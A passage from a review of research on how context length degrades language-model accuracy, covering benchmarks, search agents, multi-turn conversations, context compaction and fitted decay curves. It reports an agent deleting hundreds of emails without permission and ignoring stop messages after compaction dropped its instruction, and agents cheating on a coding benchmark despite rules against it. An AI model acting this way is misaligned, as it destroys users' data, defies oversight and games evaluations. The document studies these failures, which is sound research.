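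Other models also decline much more on some tasks than on others. GLM-5 has a relative decay of 80.6% on question answering and essentially none on learning from examples. Claude Opus 4.5 has a relative decay of 78.7% on question answering and 31.1% on reasoning. Code scores decline little in most models.

Truncation could produce much of this pattern but is unlikely to explain all of it. Cutting out the middle of the input may remove the only passage that answers a question, but a model that loses most of its labelled examples can still learn from the rest. However, Gemini models have long had million-token windows, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score still falls from 85.0 to 49.7 while its score for learning from examples is 98.3.

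Performance on one kind of task is also a poor predictor of performance on some others. Across the 26 models, the rank correlation between retrieval and code is 0.07 for lengths up to 128,000 tokens. Qwen3.6-Plus is first in retrieval and 22nd in code. Kimi K2.6 is 18th on the foundational tests and sixth on the application tests, while GPT-5.2 is third on the foundational tests and twelfth on the application tests.

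### Thinking mode in ATLAS

Models in thinking mode generally decline less. Eleven of the 15 have a relative decay below 25%, while those not in thinking mode range from 19.8% to 60.5%. But the two groups contain mostly different models, so the difference may come from other factors, such as newer training or larger windows. The table allows a closer comparison by giving the relative decay of the three models that appear in both groups, calculated from the published scores where Huang and colleagues don't state it.

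| Model | With thinking mode | Without thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.4% | 19.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.8% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5 | 31.2% | 24.6% |

Thinking mode raised the overall scores of all three models at both scopes, but two of them lost a larger share of their score on the longer inputs. In these models, it seems to improve performance in general without reliably reducing the drop on longer inputs.

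### Changes between versions

Successive versions of a model can score almost the same on shorter inputs but very differently on longer ones. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 score within about a point of each other on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but on inputs of up to a million tokens their scores rise from 58.2 to 63.2 to 67.8. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 7 points higher than Opus 4.5 up to 128,000 tokens and 19 points higher up to a million. The two DeepSeek versions differ by only about two points up to 128,000 tokens and one point up to a million, too little to show a real change.

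Some of these gains may come from larger context windows, since ATLAS would then remove less of the input. Whatever the cause, the ratio of missing points fell from 1.59 to 1.38 to 1.27 over the three GPT versions, so an estimate based on GPT-5.2 would have overstated the effect of length on its successors' ATLAS scores.

A new version can also improve on one group of tests without improving on another. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the foundational score at lengths up to a million tokens rose from 65.4 to 78.6, but the application score rose only from 55.4 to 56.3, less than its margin of error. The foundational tests rely largely on artificial puzzles, including MRCR and GraphWalks, while the application tests are closer to ordinary use. Someone who saw only the foundational scores would have expected the new version to be much better with long documents.

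### Developers' own scores

The companies that build the models publish more recent results, but on fewer tests. OpenAI reports these scores on the eight-needle version of MRCR for GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model:

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol fell 8.5 points short of a perfect score in the shorter range and 26.2 points short in the longer one, a threefold increase. GPT-6 Astra lost no points in the shorter range, so its increase can't be expressed as a ratio. In the longer range, it lost a seventh as many points as GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures use each model's best score across effort settings, so a user who chooses a cheaper setting may get worse results.

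OpenAI gives no MRCR scores for the Claude and Gemini models in the same comparison, and Anthropic has emphasised other tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists GraphWalks as its long-context test. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published six weeks later, instead lists ProgramBench, which the earlier card had grouped with the coding benchmarks. Readers therefore can't use these headline tests to compare the companies' models or to follow one company's progress across releases. Developers also seldom report tests that control the position of the relevant material.

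Published scores also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents a newer frontier model than GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents a newer one in the Claude line. ATLAS, from May 2026, includes none of these models.

### Near-perfect scores at a million tokens

GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores barely change with context length. This could mean that length no longer affects the model much, or that MRCR is now too easy to show the effect. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, suggested on the day of the model's announcement that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges with long context processing".

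The improvement is real progress on a demanding task. GPT-5.6 Sol lost a quarter of the points on the same test, so the longer inputs were still difficult for at least one recent model. GPT-6 Astra must keep track of eight nearly identical requests across hundreds of thousands of tokens and reproduce the right reply almost word for word. This task is much more like the situations in which distractors caused failures in earlier experiments than a needle test with one conspicuous sentence.

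But a high score on MRCR doesn't establish that the model will do equally well on other long inputs. GPT-5.5 improved greatly on the foundational tests but barely on the application tests, so it would be premature to infer from MRCR that GPT-6 Astra can compare a thousand pages of contracts as reliably as it compares ten.

A harder version of the test could help show whether length affects GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on this task. Experimenters could increase the number of identical requests until the model made mistakes on short inputs, then lengthen the conversation while keeping that number fixed. If errors stayed about as common at a million tokens as at 8,000, length would matter little for this task. If they became much more common, that would suggest the current version is too easy to reveal the effect.

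The test would also need to be much larger to measure rare errors. ATLAS has about 100 MRCR questions at each length, so even a perfect score would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%, which is too high for many safety-critical uses. The full ATLAS protocol already requires about 1.7 billion input tokens per model, which would cost roughly $17,000 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $10 per million. Detecting a doubling of errors from 2% to 4% would take about 1,100 questions, which at a million tokens each would cost about $11,000 for a single task at a single length.

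## Evidence from long conversations and agent runs

Benchmarks such as ATLAS set the length of each input in advance, but an agent's input grows as it works. According to *Slipstream* (2026), the agent adds each step to its context, including its reasoning and the tool results, so any mistakes stay there too.

Context length therefore rises together with the amount of competing material, the number of earlier mistakes and the difficulty of the task. Suppose an agent correctly answers 90% of easy questions in runs of 20,000 tokens and 30% of hard ones in runs of 150,000, and length itself doesn't reduce its accuracy. Its error rate would still be seven times as high in the longer runs. But agent runs can also reveal failures that single-question tests can't, such as abandoning a search too early or losing track of an instruction received hours before.

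### Search agents that stop early

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models as search agents on three sets of difficult questions. BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch require searching the web, while BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents. The agents could take up to 100 turns and had context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. Another model classified how each run ended, and its labels matched human labels in 98.7% of 300 runs.

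The table shows the results on a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, averaged over five attempts at each.

| Model | Correct | Confident but wrong | Uncertain and wrong | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0% | 11.6% | 33.6% | 19.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8% | 8.0% | 19.6% | 38.6% |
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6% | 10.6% | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 5.2% |

None of these runs ended because the agent ran out of turns or space. In most failures, the agent either gave up or answered while admitting that it had not verified every detail. These two outcomes became much more common as runs grew longer, while confident wrong answers were more frequent in short runs. The proportions also depend on the questions. On xbench-DeepSearch, confident wrong answers made up 23% to 27% of runs, and the other two failures together made up 14% to 22%.

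Even when a model failed on questions it usually solved, giving up and uncertain wrong answers were common, so at least some agents stopped too soon. To see what preceded these failures, the researchers labelled steps as struggling if the agent kept failing or made no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with more struggling steps generally had more of these failures. Longer runs also generally had more of them when the share of struggling steps was similar. Length therefore helps predict these failures, but it may not cause them, because the runs compared were on different questions, and a hard question can cause both a long run and a failure.

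Telling the agent up to twice to keep searching barely reduced how often it gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer. On BrowseComp, the combined rate of these failures fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen.

### Shorter contexts and more searching

Xia and colleagues then tested seven ways of keeping the context short. The table shows the BrowseComp results for five of them. The other two, which write summaries at different moments, had similar results. All columns except the last are for Qwen.

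| Method | Accuracy | Gave up, or uncertain and wrong | No answer | Tool calls | GLM-4.7 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 21.7 | 33.8% |
| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 | 49.0% |
| Delete old tool results at 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 40.8 | 46.0% |
| Keep only the latest tool results | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 40.5 | 42.0% |
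| Keep the latest results and summarise | 48.2% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 46.8 | 44.6% |
| Delegate searches to other agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 | 44.0% |

Every method raised accuracy, but much of the effect was to replace one kind of failure with another. With summaries, Qwen almost never gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer, but it ran out of turns or space in 38% of runs. It also made more than twice as many tool calls, so the gain in accuracy reflects more searching as well as a shorter context. Lowering the threshold for summaries from 64,000 to 32,000 tokens cut the rate of giving up and uncertain wrong answers from 20.2% to 2.4%, but accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

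The best method depended on the model and the questions. Delegation worked best for Qwen on BrowseComp but not for GLM-4.7. On BrowseComp-Plus, keeping only the latest tool results raised GLM-4.7's accuracy from 65.6% to 80.2%, which cut its error rate by about 42%, while delegation raised its accuracy only to 71.2%.

An agent's own doubts can also help filter out unreliable runs. A majority vote over eight runs of Qwen with its full context on each BrowseComp question was 52.7% accurate. Excluding runs in which the agent gave up or expressed doubt raised accuracy to 62.3%. Confidence alone is a less dependable sign of a correct answer, since Qwen's confident answers were right 98% of the time on BrowseComp-Plus but only 78% on BrowseComp and 69% on xbench-DeepSearch.

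### One instruction spread over several messages

Conversations allow a better control than searches do, because an experimenter can give a model the same information all at once. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, the first message asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In the control, the tested model received all the pieces as a list in one message.

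The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks, with ten runs per instruction. Scores in the one-message control averaged 95.1% of those with the original instructions, so rewording did little harm. Spreading the pieces over several messages lowered scores by an average of 39%. The table compares the control with the split version for two of the strongest models, with error ratios calculated from the published scores.

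| Task | GPT-4.1, one message and split | Error ratio | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one message and split | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 88.7%, 72.6% | 2.4 | 95.7%, 68.1% | 7.4 |
| Database queries | 86.5%, 46.0% | 4.0 | 94.9%, 43.8% | 11 |
| Commands to other software | 98.5%, 62.9% | 25 | 98.1%, 36.3% | 34 |
| School mathematics | 89.7%, 70.7% | 2.8 | 89.3%, 64.3% | 3.3 |

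The control doesn't match the total length, because a split conversation also contains the model's earlier replies. Length is still unlikely to be the main cause. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when an instruction was split over two messages, and splitting it over as many as eight made little further difference. If length were the main cause, reliability should have kept falling with each added message. Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed the missing details and proposed a full solution too early, then relied on it after the user had supplied the real details.

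Repeating all the pieces in a final message raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%. The model scored 90.9% when it received the pieces in one message with no earlier conversation. It had all the information in both cases, so the earlier conversation evidently made it less accurate, multiplying its errors by about 2.6.

When the instructions were split, models could often still do the task, but much less consistently. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). Splitting the instructions lowered the scores of the good runs by an average of 16% and more than doubled the gap between good and bad runs. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, keeping 64% and 61% of their original scores.

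### Repeats of the conversation experiment in 2026

Later experiments show that the problem persists in newer models, but they support different explanations of its cause. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compared conversations in which users clarify, reject or revise a request with matched single messages. Frontier models performed worse in the conversations, and their performance could stay lower or fall further as the conversation continued.

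*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated the three-way comparison with 750 questions that require combining several facts. For some systems, the rewording caused much of the loss, which already appeared in the one-message control. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the original result to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to a lack of ability. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to perform 92% to 100% as well in conversations as with a single message.

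Models differ widely in how much accuracy they lose over multiple turns. In the medical tests of *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), presenting the possible answers one after another instead of together lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for GPT-5.2, 16.8 for GPT-4o and 29.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. Results from real dialogues are harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports that GPT-5's average score on patients' questions fell from 75.2 to 59.0 between the first question and the next, but the later questions were different and may have been harder.

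### Earlier mistakes left in the context

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) introduces a task that separates the effect of past mistakes from the effect of length. The model receives a list of words, each with a number. In each turn, the experimenters name a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

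Qwen3-32B and other models became less accurate per turn as the run went on. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. If accuracy per turn were constant at p, the chance of completing t turns without a mistake would be p^t, so a model with 99% accuracy per turn would take about 69 turns to fall to 50%.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy at turn 100. A history with no mistakes isolates the effect of length. Smaller models lost accuracy even with this history, but the largest ones, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect. As the share of mistakes rose, the large models lost accuracy too.

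Thinking mode removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the experiment deleted reasoning from earlier turns. Either could explain the result. Asking other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Thinking mode may also help less on other tasks. The reasoning models in Laban and colleagues' experiment still did badly in split conversations, and Xia and colleagues' search agents reasoned at every step but became more likely to give up as failed attempts accumulated.

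Past mistakes can also be harmful in ordinary tasks. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers in the context lowered performance by 10% to 62%, averaged across subjects, and that the harm grew with the number of mistakes. On hard multiple-choice science questions, more than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated a mistake from the context. If the context contained one of the three wrong options, random errors would repeat it a third of the time, though that share would be higher if the context contained more than one.

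*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that showing small programming models their own failed attempt lowered the share of problems they solved by 6.1 percentage points. Adding a similar amount of code from other, solved problems had no effect, so length wasn't the cause. The harm appeared in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but not in one with 7 billion.

It is harder to tell how often this happens to working agents. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that the failures resembled this effect in about 20% of cases on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are subjective estimates without a control, and an agent may repeat an action because it can't find a better one. Removing old turns helped one model, Gemma-3-12B, on the running-total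 task, where only the latest total matters, but an agent that still needs facts from early turns can't discard them so easily.

### How compaction loses instructions

Compaction, which replaces older material with a summary, often starts when the context fills 90% to 95% of the window. The program pauses the task and asks a model to summarise the progress, the main decisions and the next steps.

Summaries of longer histories have proportionally less room for detail. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), when the input grew 48-fold, from 2,000 to 96,000 tokens, summaries grew only about threefold, so each summary token represented about 16 times as much text. Asking for a very detailed summary barely made it longer.

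A standing instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" is easy to lose because the agent can continue the task without it. Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, reported an example in February 2026. Yue had asked OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told to. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that this had worked on a test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The agent started deleting emails and continued despite several messages telling it to stop. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

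The cause is widely reported, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) shows that it rests on Yue's own account. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she is unsure whether a leftover instruction to "be proactive" also contributed. The loss of the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after the later messages.

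In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and a similar instruction. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction at 100,000 tokens and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the other 25 (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. Compaction was therefore a major cause, but an agent can also disobey an instruction that is still in its context. The sessions used only 20 random seeds, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 100 independent trials.

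In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long histories and found that summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Some summarising models kept about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but retention fell as histories grew. Many of these histories were made by joining separate conversations on similar topics, so the histories may be less coherent than a single real session. But summaries also lost most of the instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks, keeping at most 28.6%. Having a small model copy instructions into a separate list, and adding that list to each summary, preserved more than 90% of the inserted instructions.

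*RECAP* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard, which is to keep the original task prompt alongside the summary. This protects rules in the first message but not rules the user adds later.

### Missing rules and unchanged scores

Lost instructions may not show up in an agent's benchmark score. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on long research and programming tasks, triggering compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex is an older model with a smaller window. On PaperBench, a test of reproducing published research, it scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above.

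One of the programming benchmarks includes three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. The first compaction summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Some of this increase may come from differences between models, because the models that compact most often produce more of the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Agents started cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules do not explain when cheating began.

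The agents could recover their progress by rereading files they had saved, but the rules existed only in the context. The researchers found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of users' descriptions of what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A test that scores only the finished product would miss most of the harm from losing these instructions.

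The stable scores are among the few data on how current models handle long contexts in realistic work, but they don't show that length is harmless. Raising the threshold lengthens the context but also reduces the number of summaries. If long contexts and summaries both cause errors, the two effects could cancel out. The experiment also covered only a few tasks, with two runs of each per setting, and used at most 38% of the larger windows. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks, but gives no error rates by length. A run that long can't fit in a million-token window, so the claim also depends on how well the agent uses notes or summaries. Experimenters could isolate the effect of length by copying a run at one point and continuing it from histories that contain the same facts, rules and mistakes but different amounts of filler.

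## Fitted curves and how well they predict untested lengths

Developers can rarely test a model at every length its users will need, and they can estimate the rest only by fitting a formula to results at a few lengths. Almost any smooth formula can look convincing on the results used to fit it, so the useful test is whether it predicts results left out of the fit. In the few studies that ran this test, predictions for lengths between those used in the fit were often reasonable, but predictions for longer inputs were unreliable.

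### Five formulas and two ways to test them

Suppose a model gets 5% of questions wrong at 1,000 tokens and 10% wrong at 10,000. The table shows what five common formulas then predict for 100,000 tokens. L is the context length, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data.

| Form | Formula | Predicted error at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in length | error = a + b L | 60% |
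| Linear in log length | error = a + b ln L | 15% |
| Exponential | accuracy = A e^(−L/τ) | 48% |
| Power law | error = a L^b | 20% |
| Threshold | error stays low up to a length L*, then jumps | 10% or far more, depending on L* |

The first four formulas pass exactly through both measured points, but their predictions differ by a factor of four. Only the power law multiplies the error rate by the same number (here about 1.23) each time the length doubles. The threshold formula isn't much use until a test has found the threshold.

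Finding a threshold also requires comparable questions on both sides of it. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) looks for one in Qwen2.5-7B, using texts at their natural lengths instead of padded ones. The short texts, averaging 1,000 tokens, come from one question set, and the long texts, averaging 95,000, come from another. The different questions could therefore explain a drop in accuracy between them.

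Leave-one-length-out testing mostly checks interpolation, or prediction between tested lengths. With results at eight lengths, the analyst fits the formula to seven, predicts the eighth, and repeats until each length has been left out once. To check extrapolation, the analyst fits the formula to short inputs only and compares its predictions with results on longer inputs. Researchers usually summarise the misses by their root mean square, an average that gives large misses extra weight. This is the "typical miss" reported below.

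### A formula for counting records

Shan, Hu and colleagues applied both tests to a counting task in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026). They scattered between 1 and 20 records, each giving a city's score in an invented audit, through Paul Graham's essays and asked how many records there were. They used 14 different counts and eight lengths from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, with 30 passages for each combination.

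The twelve model groups were four sizes of Qwen3, four of Gemma 4, two Nemotron models from Nvidia, and one pair of models each from GLM and Ministral. Each group answered with and without thinking mode, or with separate reasoning and ordinary versions of the model. Thinking mode raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 points, depending on the group.

In thinking mode, models tend to list the records one by one before giving the total. The researchers therefore treated the count as a chain of steps that must all succeed:

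accuracy = (1 − a)(1 − g)^N

Here N is the number of records, g is the probability of failing at one step, and a is the probability of a failure unrelated to the number of records. If a is zero and g is 1%, accuracy is 95% with 5 records and 82% with 20. If a longer input doubles g to 2%, accuracy falls to 90% and 67% respectively. The error rate nearly doubles in both cases, but accuracy drops by 5 points with 5 records and by 15 with 20.

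With a separate g for each length, the formula predicted accuracy fairly well at counts left out of the fit. It typically missed the median accuracy of the twelve groups by 3.6 points, and the accuracy of individual groups by between 2.2 and 12.2 points. For answers without thinking mode, the researchers used a different formula, in which the model rounds a noisy estimate of the count. That formula typically missed the medians by 15.2 points.

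Shan and colleagues calculated g from the final answers and did not observe individual steps failing, so these results don't establish that the steps fail independently.

### Five ways for length to affect each step

Predicting accuracy at an untested length also requires a rule for how g grows. The researchers compared five rules for s = 1 − g, the probability that a step succeeds. In the table, x rises evenly from 0 at 1,000 tokens to 1 at 100,000, and z does the same on a logarithmic scale. The constants s₀, r and b come from the fit. All misses are in percentage points.

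| Rule for step success | Median of 12 groups, one length left out | Qwen3-32B, one length left out | Gemma-4-31B, one length left out | Qwen3-32B, extrapolated | Gemma-4-31B, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: s₀(1 − r x) | 4.9 | 15.5 | 7.0 | 44.0 | 18.4 |
| Logarithmic: s₀(1 − r z) | 9.0 | 27.4 | 13.8 | 56.0 | 28.4 |
| Exponential: s₀ e^(−b x) | 5.0 | 15.9 | 7.1 | 44.1 | 18.5 |
| Power law: s₀ e^(−b z) | 9.0 | 27.6 | 13.8 | 56.0 | 28.4 |
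| Reciprocal: s₀ ÷ (1 + b x) | 5.0 | 16.3 | 7.2 | 44.3 | 18.6 |

The medians cover 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. The next two columns cover 1,000 to 100,000, a range over which the researchers tested only two models. For the last two columns, they fitted the rules to results at up to 20,000 tokens and checked their predictions at nine lengths from 25,000 to 100,000.

The linear rule was more accurate than the logarithmic one in 11 of the 12 groups between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens. The exception was the smaller Nemotron model, where the linear rule was typically off by 15.3 points and the logarithmic one by 12.0. In the experiment with outdated values, however, accuracy fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so the best rule seems to depend on the task.

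The linear, exponential and reciprocal rules did about equally well because they are almost identical when b x is small. The reciprocal rule has the same shape as the attention-mass formula with a fixed margin, but its good results are not evidence for that theory, because the linear rule did about as well.

Interpolation with the linear rule was accurate enough for a rough estimate in most groups, typically missing by 2 to 15 points. But a 5-point miss is too large if the predicted error rate is only 5%.

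### Why the short tests gave no warning

All five rules failed badly when extrapolated to longer contexts. For Qwen3-32B, their predictions were less accurate than using the average of the actual longer-context results at every length, though an analyst would not know that average in advance.

In thinking mode, Qwen3-32B averaged 98.0% correct and Gemma-4-31B averaged 98.8% on tests of up to 20,000 tokens. The published averages imply that accuracy at the nine longer lengths was only about 50% for Qwen and 78% for Gemma. A formula fitted to the short lengths has little decline to extrapolate because accuracy there is nearly flat.

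Qwen's result also partly reflects the model's original context limit of 32,768 tokens, which an analyst could have looked up. For this test, the researchers switched off YaRN, a method for extending that limit. Seven of the nine longer lengths exceeded the original limit.

The output limit also caused some of the failures. The researchers allowed 4,096 tokens of output in thinking mode and counted unfinished answers as wrong. At 100,000 tokens with only one record to find, Qwen was right in 14 of 30 trials with thinking mode and 22 of 30 without it. In 12 of its 16 failures in thinking mode, it ran out of output tokens, and in the other four it gave a wrong total. Nine of the 12 unfinished answers were repeating phrases, so a higher limit might not have helped in those nine cases. A curve fitted to these results reflects the output limit as well as the model and the task.

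Accuracy did not fall steadily in every series. Without thinking mode and with 20 records, Gemma-4-31B was right in 0 of 30 trials at 5,000 tokens, 21 of 30 at 8,000, and 0 of 30 at 15,000. Given the result at 5,000 tokens, any formula in which accuracy can only fall with length would predict no correct answers at 8,000. Chance can't explain a difference this large, and Shan and colleagues found no cause. Predictions for lengths between two tested ones can therefore also fail completely, although most did not.

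### Decay laws for reading an access log

*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) compared decay laws on a task closer to an agent's work. A model reads a log of numbered events that grant, withdraw or restore services' permission to write to databases and other resources. It then decides whether a given service may write. The logs come in pairs with opposite correct answers, and the two logs in a pair differ only in the order of the deciding events or in one detail of them.

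The researchers tested three open models on 60 pairs at each of six lengths, from 8 to 256 events. The longest logs were only about 7,000 tokens. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model's score leans more towards denial in a case it should deny than in one it should approve. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. As the logs grew from 8 to 256 events, AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.53 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.90 to 0.68 for phi-4, a Microsoft model.

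For each model, the next table gives the typical error at a length left out of the fit, and the error at 256 events when the law is fitted only to logs of up to 64 events. A positive value for the second error means the law predicted too high an AUC. T is the number of events, and d is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average scores for the two kinds of case.

| Law | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | phi-4 |
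|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: AUC − 0.5 = A e^(−T/τ) | 0.028, −0.017 | 0.030, −0.010 | 0.080, −0.154 |
| Exponential with a floor: AUC = f + A e^(−T/τ) | 0.032, −0.017 | 0.054, +0.108 | 0.050, −0.066 |
| Exponential separation: d = d₀ e^(−T/τ) | 0.030, −0.019 | 0.035, −0.016 | 0.088, −0.165 |
| Accumulating interference: 1/d² = 1/d₀² + T/c | 0.048, +0.059 | 0.042, +0.075 | 0.046, −0.051 |
| Power law: d = k T^(−p) | 0.071, +0.057 | 0.059, +0.094 | 0.045, −0.041 |

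The plain exponential law interpolated best for both Qwen models. It also extrapolated much better than in the counting task, predicting their AUC at 256 events to within 0.02. But both models were close to guessing at that length, and an exponential decay towards 0.5 is bound to predict well once a model's AUC has reached 0.5. At 128 events, where Qwen2.5-14B could still distinguish some cases, the law underestimated its AUC by 0.063.

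Phi-4's AUC fell to 0.66 by 128 events and then levelled off, so the plain exponential predicted far too steep a decline. Adding a floor improved the fit, but the accumulating-interference and power laws then did about equally well at the lengths left out of the fit. The researchers propose accepting a law only if its leave-one-length-out error is below 0.05, but for phi-4 every law missed at least one length by more than that.

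An accurate AUC curve still doesn't give the error rate, so someone who relied on it would misjudge how many valid requests a model refuses. As logs grew from 8 to 256 events, the share of requests that phi-4 denied rose from 43% to 94%, and the two Qwen models also denied more. The researchers' model of the decline wrongly predicted how this share would change with length for all three language models.

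### Decay that depends on the contents of the log

The exponential law's decay length, τ, is the number of log lines over which a model's advantage over guessing shrinks to about 37% of its former value. It was 69 lines for Qwen2.5-7B and 108 for Qwen2.5-14B, but these values apply only to this mix of events and irrelevant lines. When Guo and Guo varied the mix for both models, using logs of 64 and 256 lines, a formula based on length alone fitted the results poorly.

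The curve fit well once event lines and irrelevant lines had separate penalties. An event line did about nine times as much harm as an irrelevant one in the 7B model and about four times as much in the 14B model. At those rates, the 7B model's chance of linking the right events to the question would halve after roughly 40 event lines or 350 irrelevant ones.

Events involving other services and resources did the most harm. Raising the number of changes to the permission in question from 3 to 17 at a fixed length changed the AUC by no more than 0.015 in either model, although the researchers had expected these repeated changes to do the most damage.

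One of their most accurate predictions was about missing information rather than length. They built a memory that could hold only a limited number of records and, before testing any model, registered predictions of how accuracy would fall as it dropped records. These predictions were off by about 0.02 on average. Losses of this kind, like those from an overflowing context window, are easier to predict than context rot.

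### Errors in long outputs

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, varied the length of the output. They asked five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to repeat a simple operation N times. The tasks were replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, adding two long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols used in quantum mechanics. An answer counted as correct only if every position was right. The outputs were far shorter than the models' context windows, so the results provide little evidence about long inputs. The experiments test the common assumption that each step has the same independent chance of error.

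With a constant error rate per step, β, accuracy would be e^(−βN), which is another way of writing the p^t formula for the running-total task. The researchers rejected this formula on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short outputs and then fell faster than the formula allows. Their own version lets the rate grow with the length of the output:

accuracy = e^(−β N α^(N−1))

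The growth factor α was between 1.003 and 1.10. Three other formulas for a sudden drop fitted about as well, so we can't tell from the data which is correct. But the four formulas' estimates of the length at which accuracy reaches 50% were typically within 6% of each other. A drop within the tested lengths can therefore be easy to locate even when its exact shape is uncertain.

The researchers also used their fits to predict how often a model would get every piece right if it split a long multiplication into two or three pieces. If the pieces fail independently, the chance of getting both halves right is the square of the accuracy at half the length. The measured rate was 3% to 6% higher than predicted for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% to 31% lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

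### Errors over many steps

Assuming a constant error rate per step works better in some agent tests, but it can still give misleading forecasts. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) compared geometric, linear and threshold formulas for nine models on four tasks. The geometric formula, which assumes a constant rate, fitted best in 28 of the 36 model-task combinations. In the other eight, accuracy held up and then dropped sharply.

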